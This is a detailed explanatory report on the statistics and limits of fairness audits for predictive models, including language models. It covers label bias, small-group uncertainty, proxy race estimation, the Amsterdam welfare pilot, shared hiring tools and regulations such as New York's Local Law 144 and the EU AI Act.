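Changing a fifth of the positive labels did at least as much damage on the Adult and NIH data as removing the group. On COMPAS and Folktables, neither change had a statistically significant effect. The last column helps explain the difference, because a model can learn to treat a group worse only if its inputs reveal who belongs to the group. If they don't, the wrong labels tend to lower the true positive rate of both groups.

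Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving a group out of the training data may be better than including it with biased labels. Their evidence is weak. When they changed 20% of the positive labels, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation.

The damage was visible in this experiment because the test labels didn't contain the added errors. In practice, training and test labels usually come from the same source, so the evaluator may see no gap.

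### When a fairness constraint can undo the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under some conditions, a developer can recover the best possible model from biased labels without knowing which are wrong. The developer does this by requiring the model to satisfy equal opportunity (equal true positive rates across groups) according to the biased labels.

Suppose 80% of the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, whom the best possible model would accept are qualified. The records are correct for group A but list 40% of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified. Only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the group B applicants whom the best model would accept are therefore labelled qualified. Ordinary training minimises disagreement with the labels, and because fewer than half of these applicants are labelled qualified, it produces a model that rejects everyone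 in group B.

An equal-opportunity constraint prevents the model from rejecting everyone in group B. Doing so would give group B a true positive rate of zero, so the model would have to reject everyone in group A too, which causes many errors if group A is large. The best model still satisfies the constraint because the wrong labels fell at random on group B's qualified applicants. Those still labelled qualified are a random sample of all those who are qualified, so the best model's true positive rate is the same as before.

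The proof requires several conditions:

- Both groups have the same true base rate, and the best model is wrong equally often in both.
- Group A's labels are correct, and the errors in group B fall at random on its positive cases.
- There is enough data to ignore sampling error.
- Group B is not too large, and the outcome is not too hard to predict.

For the last condition, let r be group B's share of the population, η the best model's error rate and ν the share of group B's positive labels that are wrong. If no cases are missing from the data, the method works when

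(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.4. If group B is a quarter of the population, the left side is 0.44 and the method succeeds. With a group of that size, the method works for any ν below 1 as long as η is below one third. The full theorem also allows positive or negative cases from group B to be missing at random, and adds a second inequality.

When labels are wrong, the equalized odds constraint rules out the best model because that model appears to raise false alarms in group B, as in the hospital example. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity. They are right if positive cases are missing from the data, because the best model then selects a smaller share of the group B cases that remain. But if wrong labels are the only problem, the best model still selects equal shares of both groups.

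The conditions on base rates and random errors are the hardest to meet. A developer can't confirm equal base rates from the biased records, just as the hospital couldn't tell whether group B had 300 or 400 ill patients. Errors are also often not random. If doctors mostly miss mild cases in group B, the recorded cases are more severe than the missed ones, so equal true positive rates measured on the records no longer imply that the actual rates are equal.

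### Checking labels group by group

An audit should state the source of every set of labels, such as a biopsy, a doctor's opinion, an arrest record or another model. For machine-made labels, it should also state what data the labelling model learned from. Juni and colleagues recommend reporting results against expert labels and giving the size of each gap as well as its significance. They also suggest that if a model's scores are much higher and vary much less with machine-made labels than with expert ones, the machine-made labels are too similar to the model to be an independent check.

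If better evidence is available, the evaluator should relabel a random sample from each group, preferably without telling the relabellers which group each case belongs to. In the hospital example, suppose specialists re-examine 100 of the 700 group B patients whose charts say they are well, and find that 14 are ill. That implies the charts missed about 98 ill patients in group B, so the copying model's true positive rate there is about 300/398 = 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 84%. If the specialists find no ill patients among 100 such patients from group A, the true positive rate in group A is probably at least 95%. An overall error rate from a pooled sample would not have revealed this difference.

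A model can help to decide which other cases to relabel. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for images in which people have outlined an object such as a skin lesion. The method trains models on part of the data, applies them to the rest and marks the areas where their confident predictions differ from the human outline. The evaluator can then compare groups by how often this happens and whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small. The models may be less accurate for one group, so these counts only indicate where labels may be wrong.

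When no better label exists, the evaluator can compare results across several proxies, ideally ones that are likely to fail for different reasons. Arrests and convictions both depend on whom the police stop, so agreement between them is weak evidence about bias in policing. Comparing arrests with anonymous surveys of offending is more informative, even though people may lie in surveys.

The audit should also report the break-even bias, the smallest amount of label bias that would reverse its conclusion. Suppose the hospital accepts a gap of up to five points in true positive rates. According to the charts, the copying model catches all 300 ill patients in group B. If it missed every ill patient whom the doctors missed, 16 such patients would be enough to bring its true positive rate below 95%. The model would therefore no longer count as fair if 2.3% of the 700 "well" patients in group B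 were in fact ill, and the estimate from the specialists' sample is 14%.

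## Whether a fairness result holds for small groups, new sites and later versions

A fairness audit tests one version of a model on one sample of people. Its result may not hold for the rest of a small group, for another hospital or for next year's version of the model.

### Sampling error in a small group

Suppose a sepsis model detects 16 of the 20 septic patients in a small group (a true positive rate of 80%) and 900 of the 1,000 in a large one (90%). The 95% confidence interval for the small group's rate runs from 58% to 92%, so the model might be 32 percentage points worse for the small group than for the large one, or 2 points better.

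The range of 58% to 92% is a Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". The software package *meval* (2025) uses it for metrics such as sensitivity. If r is the observed rate among n cases and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Here n counts only the septic patients, so a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 2% provides just 20.

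Audits often ignore group size and call a model unfair whenever a gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, such as 20 percentage points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that such a limit is the same for a group of 10 people as for a group of 10,000. They instead test whether chance could explain the gap in selection rates, using one method for large groups and another for small ones.

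Their calculations also show when a group is too small to test. If a model rejects 30% of all applicants, it must reject at least 6 people in a group of 10 before the test finds a disadvantage, and if it rejects half of all applicants, it must reject 9 of the 10. If it rejects 90%, the test can't find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even when the model rejects all of them.

### Combined groups and many comparisons

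A model can work well for women and for Black patients on average but badly for Black women, so auditors also check combined groups. Two sexes, five age bands and six racial categories make 60 groups. In a test set with 1,000 septic patients, that leaves about 17 per group. If each group had 17 septic patients and the model's true positive rate were really 80% in all 60, the best and worst observed rates would still differ by about 43 points on average by chance.

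Testing each group for significance also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 60 tests of a perfectly fair model produce three on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 95%. The Holm correction limits that chance to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few important groups in advance.

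In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used American census data to measure how unstable such results are. Changing only the random seed in ordinary training changed which combination of race and sex was worst off 58% of the time. Methods that narrowed a gap by race or by sex also made things worse for combined groups in 70% of cases, but simply rerunning ordinary training did so in 55%. One method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, made things worse for them in 94% of cases, mainly because it made the model about 13 points less accurate for everybody.

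New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to report results for combined groups. According to Tomar, the city's rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. A minimum count would make more sense than a percentage. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, 2% is 2,000 people, enough for a useful estimate, but in a pool of 500 it is only 10.

### What "no significant difference" shows

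A test that finds no significant difference may simply have too few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

positive cases in each group. For true positive rates of 80% and 85%, that is about 900. At a base rate of 10%, the evaluator must test 9,000 patients per group, and at 2%, 45,000.

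| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | Positive cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a gap between 80% and 85% | About 900 |
| Detect the same gap while correcting for 60 comparisons | About 2,000 |
| Show that the gap is under 5 points, if both rates are really 80% | About 1,350 |

A claim of fairness requires an equivalence test, which the last row describes. The evaluator concludes that the gap is acceptable only if its whole confidence interval lies within a limit set in advance. Few researchers set this limit in advance. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies, of which 11 checked fairness between groups of mothers and none set a limit beforehand.

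*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 4 to 20 scores 4, and any gap whose interval includes zero scores 0. This is useful in training because it stops a developer from sacrificing accuracy to reduce a gap that is only noise. The score would be misleading as a certificate of fairness, because an auditor could lower it by testing fewer people.

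Evaluators can make a negative result more convincing by checking that their audit would have caught a real bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correction. They also planted biases of known size, and the audit's estimates tracked those sizes, so the audit could probably have detected a substantial bias. But candidates gained as much from being listed first as from any demographic trait, so an audit that always lists one group first could easily find a bias that isn't there.

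### When nobody recorded people's groups

Many organisations can't fill in a two-by-two table for each group because they never asked people their race. A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues show how to use these probabilities to put bounds on the true gap between groups.

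Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a tax audit, and names and addresses divide them into two types.

| | Probability of belonging to group B | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 80% | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Type 2 | 20% | 500 | 90 (18%) |

One way to estimate the gap is to count each type 1 person as 80% of a member of group B and 20% of a non-member, and to do the reverse for type 2. This gives selection rates of 27.6% for group B and 20.4% for everyone else, a gap of 7.2 points. The other way is to fit a straight line relating the selection rate to the probability of belonging to group B. The rate rises by 12 points when the probability rises by 60 points, so it would rise by 20 points if the probability went from 0% to 100%.

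The true gap lies between 7.2 and 20 points if the model flags members of group B more often than other people of the same type, and flags type 1 more often than type 2 within each true group. If both relationships are reversed, the lower estimate becomes the upper bound and the higher one becomes the lower bound. If only one is reversed, both estimates can be too low or both too high. For a gap in true positive rates, the probabilities must also be right among the positive cases.

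An evaluator must learn the true group of some of the people to check these conditions. Meta surveyed users when it had to measure racial disparities in its advertising after a lawsuit. Researchers studying American tax audits matched taxpayers to voter records that list race. Using a subsample of people whose true group was known, Elzayn and colleagues got bounds up to 5.5 times narrower than those of earlier methods on voter and COMPAS data.

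Missing labels can also affect which model an audit selects. In Tomar's benchmark, the audit picked the fairest of five training methods by various criteria. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods changed the pick in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it more often, in 53.8%.

This doesn't show that missing labels are harmless. The 53.8% for the reruns includes variation from drawing new rows of data, while the missing-label tests behind the 37.3% kept the same rows. Tomar also hid the labels only from the training methods and kept them for measuring fairness, whereas a real auditor would usually lack them for both. The benchmark does show that an auditor should rerun an audit before blaming a changed recommendation on missing data.

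### Fairness at another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. They asked whether the models with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston also had the smallest elsewhere, for each of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient trait such as age or sex.

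The correlation was negative in five of the 16, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was positive but below 0.5 in three more. The correlations ranged from −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, to 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age. Overall accuracy carried over to other sites much more reliably. Only one of the outside collections recorded race, so the results for race come from a single comparison.

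A gap can appear at a new site because the move affects one group more than another:

gap at new site = old gap + change in one group's rate − change in the other's.

One model was trained on Californian X-rays to recognise healthy patients. In California, the rate at which it mislabelled sick patients as healthy was only 0.1 percentage points higher for women than for men. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the old one could see different gaps.

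They also found that, among models of similar accuracy, picking the one whose internal features revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This rule is useful to a developer choosing a model before it moves to new sites, but a particular hospital can't use it to predict how large its own gap will be.

Unfairness may carry over more consistently than fairness. A follow-up, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a newer kind of model that can detect many diseases without separate training for each. Across five international datasets, the model missed disease more often in groups such as Black women, and the gaps between groups were larger than for radiologists.

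Changing the language can affect a fairness result as much as changing the hospital. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave language models the same scenarios in English and Mandarin. Gender bias roughly doubled in Mandarin, while racial bias roughly halved.

*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a three-stage check for a new site. The evaluator tests the model on the original data, tests it on the new site's data, then retrains it on that site's data and tests it again. If a gap appears at the second stage and disappears at the third, training on local data may fix it. If the gap remains, the evaluator should examine the labels and consider what information the inputs lack.

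### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam had unusually good reasons to expect a fair model. In 2019, the city began developing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a task caseworkers did by hand. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested it for bias. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the project.

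The city's main metric was the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, published these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
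| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's metric makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were recorded as worth investigating. Even if the false positive share had been 13.7% in both groups, the model would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26% of the Dutch ones.

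The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. But the gap between men and women remained, and both the gap between parents and non-parents and the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew. Before the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive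 characteristics.

The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to caseworkers.

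A low threshold probably explains many of the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications. If about 7% of applications were truly worth investigating, a score at the model's threshold of 0.56 meant a risk of only about 9%. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias.

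Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The correction may have gone too far, or the applicants may have changed since the city's earlier test, which used applications from 2021 and early 2022. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, the ratio would be 1.22, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. The pilot was therefore weak evidence of a lasting bias against women, but it showed that the city couldn't rely on its earlier finding of fairness.

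### The same model name a year later

Amsterdam controlled its own model, but an organisation that uses a language model over the internet has one whose provider can change or withdraw it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how such changes affect an audit. Models from four providers, and later five, read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

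Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available to Facchini under the same name a year later. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's biases as differences in average investment, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university instead of an ordinary one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman instead of a man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
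| French name instead of a White American one | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university instead of an American one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of nine such effects showed that the pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005), although the prompts were identical. No single change was significant after correction. Each run had 5,400 requests but used only 36 founder names, six for each origin. More requests with the same names would not show whether a result for the six French names holds for other French names. The finding also comes from only one model, and the 2025 responses don't include the model version, so the cause of the change is unknown.

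Newer models also favored founders from elite universities, but the bias could take a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often and gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

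Some results changed within five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October, a change that remained significant after correction. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so the rise may be ordinary variation between runs rather than a lasting change.

### When to repeat an audit

New York lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice when their policies promised six. Google redirected requests for one Gemini model to its successor and announced this in a changelog, not in the model's responses. A yearly audit can therefore become outdated long before the next one is due. Certain events should trigger a new audit even if the yearly one isn't due.

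| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates, redirects or retires the model | Everything, with the same cases, prompts and scoring |
| The model moves to a new hospital, city or language | Each group's error rates there, at the threshold staff will use |
| The developer retrains or corrects the model, or changes the threshold | All groups and metrics, including those the correction did not target, on new cases |
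| The mix of people, the base rate or the way staff record labels changes | The labels first, then the groups affected |
| A small group has gained enough cases | Any comparison that was inconclusive before |

Providers don't announce every change, so an organisation also needs to run a short test on a schedule, for example by sending the model the same cases every month and comparing the gaps between groups. It should run the test several times at the start to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and investigate when a later result falls outside that range. It also has to keep the prompts and scoring rules and record which model version answered each request, so that it can compare results over time.

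This works for a language model because an auditor can generate as many cases as needed, whereas a hospital has to wait for patients. A group with 20 septic patients a year would take 45 years to provide the 900 cases needed to detect a five-point gap. If the hospital pools its results with those of others, it must check that the gap is similar across the hospitals. Until it has enough cases, it should report the interval for that group and describe the result as inconclusive rather than fair.

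## What fairness metrics cannot decide, and what to add to them

With correct labels and enough people in every group, an evaluator can measure a gap between groups almost exactly, but the measurement doesn't show whether the model predicts the right thing, why the gap exists, what staff do with the scores or how any particular person fares. It also usually covers one tool at one organisation, although the same tool may score the same person for ten employers. More data of the same kind won't remove these limits, because a fairness metric only compares group averages of a model's outputs.

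### The objective and the cause of a gap

A model that selects welfare claimants for investigation can be equally accurate for every group even if the office using it investigates far too many people. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit may make an unjust policy seem technically justified if it begins after the institution has chosen the objective. In the health-spending case, for example, the algorithm predicted spending well, but it should have predicted health needs.

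*The Rules of the City of New York* gives the example of an employer that scores job applicants for "culture fit". The auditor has to compare the scores of different groups, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether "culture fit" helps people do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would do well in such an audit, because the groups' selection rates would differ only by chance.

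American federal guidelines leave a similar gap. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), employers have to show that a selection test is valid for the job only if it has a disparate impact, meaning it selects one group much less often than another. An employer whose tool selects all groups at similar rates may never have to show that the tool measures anything useful.

A gap in selection rates doesn't establish discrimination. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. But in most of the large departments, women had the higher admission rate. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. The departmental figures don't establish whether the university discriminated, since they don't show how well qualified the applicants were or why the departments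 that attracted women had so few places.

American law makes employers liable for a disparate impact only if it is unjustified or avoidable. A court therefore needs to know whether the tool predicts job performance and whether the employer could have used another method with a smaller gap between groups, and it can't learn either from selection rates.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of hiring algorithms in real use. Its dataset contains 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used tools from one company, pymetrics.

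Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and the results of random people in its database as negative examples. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. It therefore favored people who played like existing staff, and the researchers had no data to test whether such people do the job better.

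They measured adverse impact with the four-fifths rule used by the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings to 5%.

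| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Share of positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The pooled ratios are all above 0.8, and pymetrics's researchers had earlier reported no problem on the same basis. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-recommended group wherever there was adverse impact, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced.

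Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling can hide such gaps. It imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With hypothetical numbers:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
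| Warehouse job | 210 of 300 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 90 of 300 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 300 of 600 (50%) | 330 of 600 (55%) | 0.91 |

Grouping similar jobs together still hid adverse impact in individual positions. For management jobs, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 15% of the positions had adverse impact on them. Pooled ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

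The summary says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the AI "discriminated" against their group. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. The word "discriminated" also goes further than the paper, which says that adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

The researchers don't yet know what caused the gaps, according to Stanford University (2026). The company tried to remove such gaps from each model before releasing it. The gaps may have arisen because the applicants for a particular job differed from the people the company had used to check the model. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the true number of affected applications is probably higher, although the percentages could be wrong in either direction. The results also may not apply to tools that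 read résumés.

### Rejection by every employer

Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of the applicants from every group. If they decide independently, about one in 9,500 people who apply to all ten will get ten rejections. If all ten use the same model with the same inputs, 40% of them will. Every employer's impact ratios would be 1.0 in both cases.

Bommasani and colleagues define "systemic rejection" as the tool recommending a person for none of the positions they applied for. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. If the tool had rejected applicants independently for each of four positions, at the average rate of 42%, only about 3% would have had no recommendation. The rate of systemic rejection also exceeded the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, at every number of applications.

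Some employers shared a model, but few applicants applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. Playing badly once could therefore hurt someone in every application that used pymetrics during that time.

Employers would agree to some extent anyway, because some people are less suited to many kinds of work. To show that the excess agreement came from sharing a vendor, the researchers compared it with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment matched the independent baseline. But Kline, Rose and Walters had made the applications about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that never shared a tool would probably agree more about real applicants.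 The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

A simulation offers better evidence that the rejected applicants were suited to some jobs. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. The researchers then simulated people applying more widely, to jobs that shared applicants with the ones those people had actually applied for. It took 25 applications to reduce the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

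No employer could discover this from its own records. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) therefore proposes that the EEOC collect information on which candidates hiring tools reject and how often those candidates are rejected elsewhere. The 2026 study was possible only because pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing theirs.

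### What people do with a score

Suppose a hiring tool recommends half of the Black applicants and half of the white ones, so its impact ratio is 1.0. If recruiters then interview 60% of the recommended white applicants and 45% of the recommended Black ones, they interview 30% of all white applicants and 22.5% of all Black applicants. The ratio is now 0.75, a disparity that an audit of the tool alone would miss.

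In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments before judging defendants rated Black defendants, on average, as riskier than the algorithm had and white defendants as less risky. Bommasani and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from hiring. Some studies found that following an algorithm's recommendations led to better or less conventional hires, while another found that people discriminated more when they decided with an algorithm than when they decided alone. Their own data include the recommendations but not whom the employers hired.

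### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year and to publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. This needs no outcome labels. In the city's example, a tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

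impact ratio = (170 / 390) / (412 / 797) = 43.6% / 51.7% = 0.84.

This is above four-fifths, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law doesn't require employers to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors may also pool data from several employers and different types of position, as the city's example does. A pooled audit of pymetrics's tools could have reported a ratio of 0.90 and missed every position with adverse impact.

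The city hasn't set a requirement for statistical significance either. In its example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

*Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audit", used in New York City's AI hiring law, because these audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. The city's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes an objection that auditors must also consider whether the scores are valid. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

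The European Union's AI Act is broader than the New York rule, but its Article 10 specifies no metric or threshold. The article requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Unlike the New York rule, it also requires them to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which would cover a proxy label such as health spending.

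These obligations were originally due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards before the obligations apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

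The relevant standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN lists a draft edition dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The standard covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under that wording, the companies that build and use a system have considerable influence over what counts as bias.

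The amended act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, in exceptional cases when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. This should make fairness metrics easier to calculate in Europe.

### Why keep the metrics

Fairness metrics are still worth calculating despite these limits. An impact ratio takes minutes to work out, and anyone can compare the ratios of two tools. ProPublica's comparison of error rates started the public debate about COMPAS, and a comparison of Black and white patients with the same score exposed the bias in the health-spending algorithm. The hiring study used selection rates, the simplest metric, and found gaps that did not show in the pooled figures. Without these ratios, an employer would have no easy way to tell which positions to investigate.

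A more serious worry is that people will stop investigating after a good result. A company can calculate many metrics and publish the one that its tool passes. Under the federal guidelines, an employer may not have to validate a test if selection rates are similar across groups. Choosing the metric in advance and publishing the counts for each position makes selective reporting harder. Questions about causes, costs and objectives need other evidence.

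### Experiments with paired applicants

To test whether a trait itself changes a decision, researchers submit pairs of applications that differ only in that trait. Social scientists call this an audit study. For example, an evaluator could send a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, which is typically white on one and typically Black on the other.

| | White name recommended | White name rejected |
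|---|---|---|
| Black name recommended | 380 | 30 |
| Black name rejected | 60 | 530 |

The tool recommends 44% of the résumés with white names and 41% of those with Black names. The three-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points, so the name probably affects the recommendation.

The pairs also provide information about individuals. The two results differ in 90 pairs, or 9%. If those had split evenly, 45 each way, the selection rates would have been equal, and a comparison of group averages would have missed the differences. The evaluator should also submit some résumés twice with the same name, because a tool that gives inconsistent answers will produce differing pairs regardless of the names.

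A broader principle, individual fairness, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. To test it in general, an evaluator needs an unbiased measure of who is similar, and anyone who had one could use it to make the decisions. Paired experiments avoid the need for this measure by creating applicants who are identical except for the trait being tested.

They can also reveal label bias. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used an experiment in which 40,208 fictitious résumés were sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The résumés showed comparable skills and experience, so the researchers attribute the gap to age discrimination.

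The researchers trained models to imitate the employers' decisions. One common remedy for bias is to resample the training data so that both age groups have the same callback rate. Resampling appeared to produce equal treatment when the models were tested against the employers' decisions, but a gap of about ten percentage points remained when the researchers corrected the test labels for discrimination.

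Their worked example shows how label bias can hide a gap in false positive rates. Here the positive outcome is a callback.

| | Young applicants | Older applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against employers' decisions | 30 / 100 = 30% | 20 / 100 = 20% | 10 points |
| After correcting 20 labels in each group | 45 / 120 = 37.5% | 5 / 80 = 6% | 31 points |

In the example, 20 young applicants got callbacks only because of their age. The model had selected 15 of them, and these become false positives. The model had also selected 15 of the 20 older applicants who missed out on callbacks because of their age, and those selections are now correct.

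The experiment shows roughly how many labels discrimination changed, but not which ones. Sariola and colleagues used a model to estimate how much age had affected each decision, then changed the labels with the largest estimated effects until both groups had the same callback rate. Training on the corrected labels reduced measured disparities by up to 60% compared with the usual remedy. They also corrected the test labels with the same procedure, so this comparison may favour their method.

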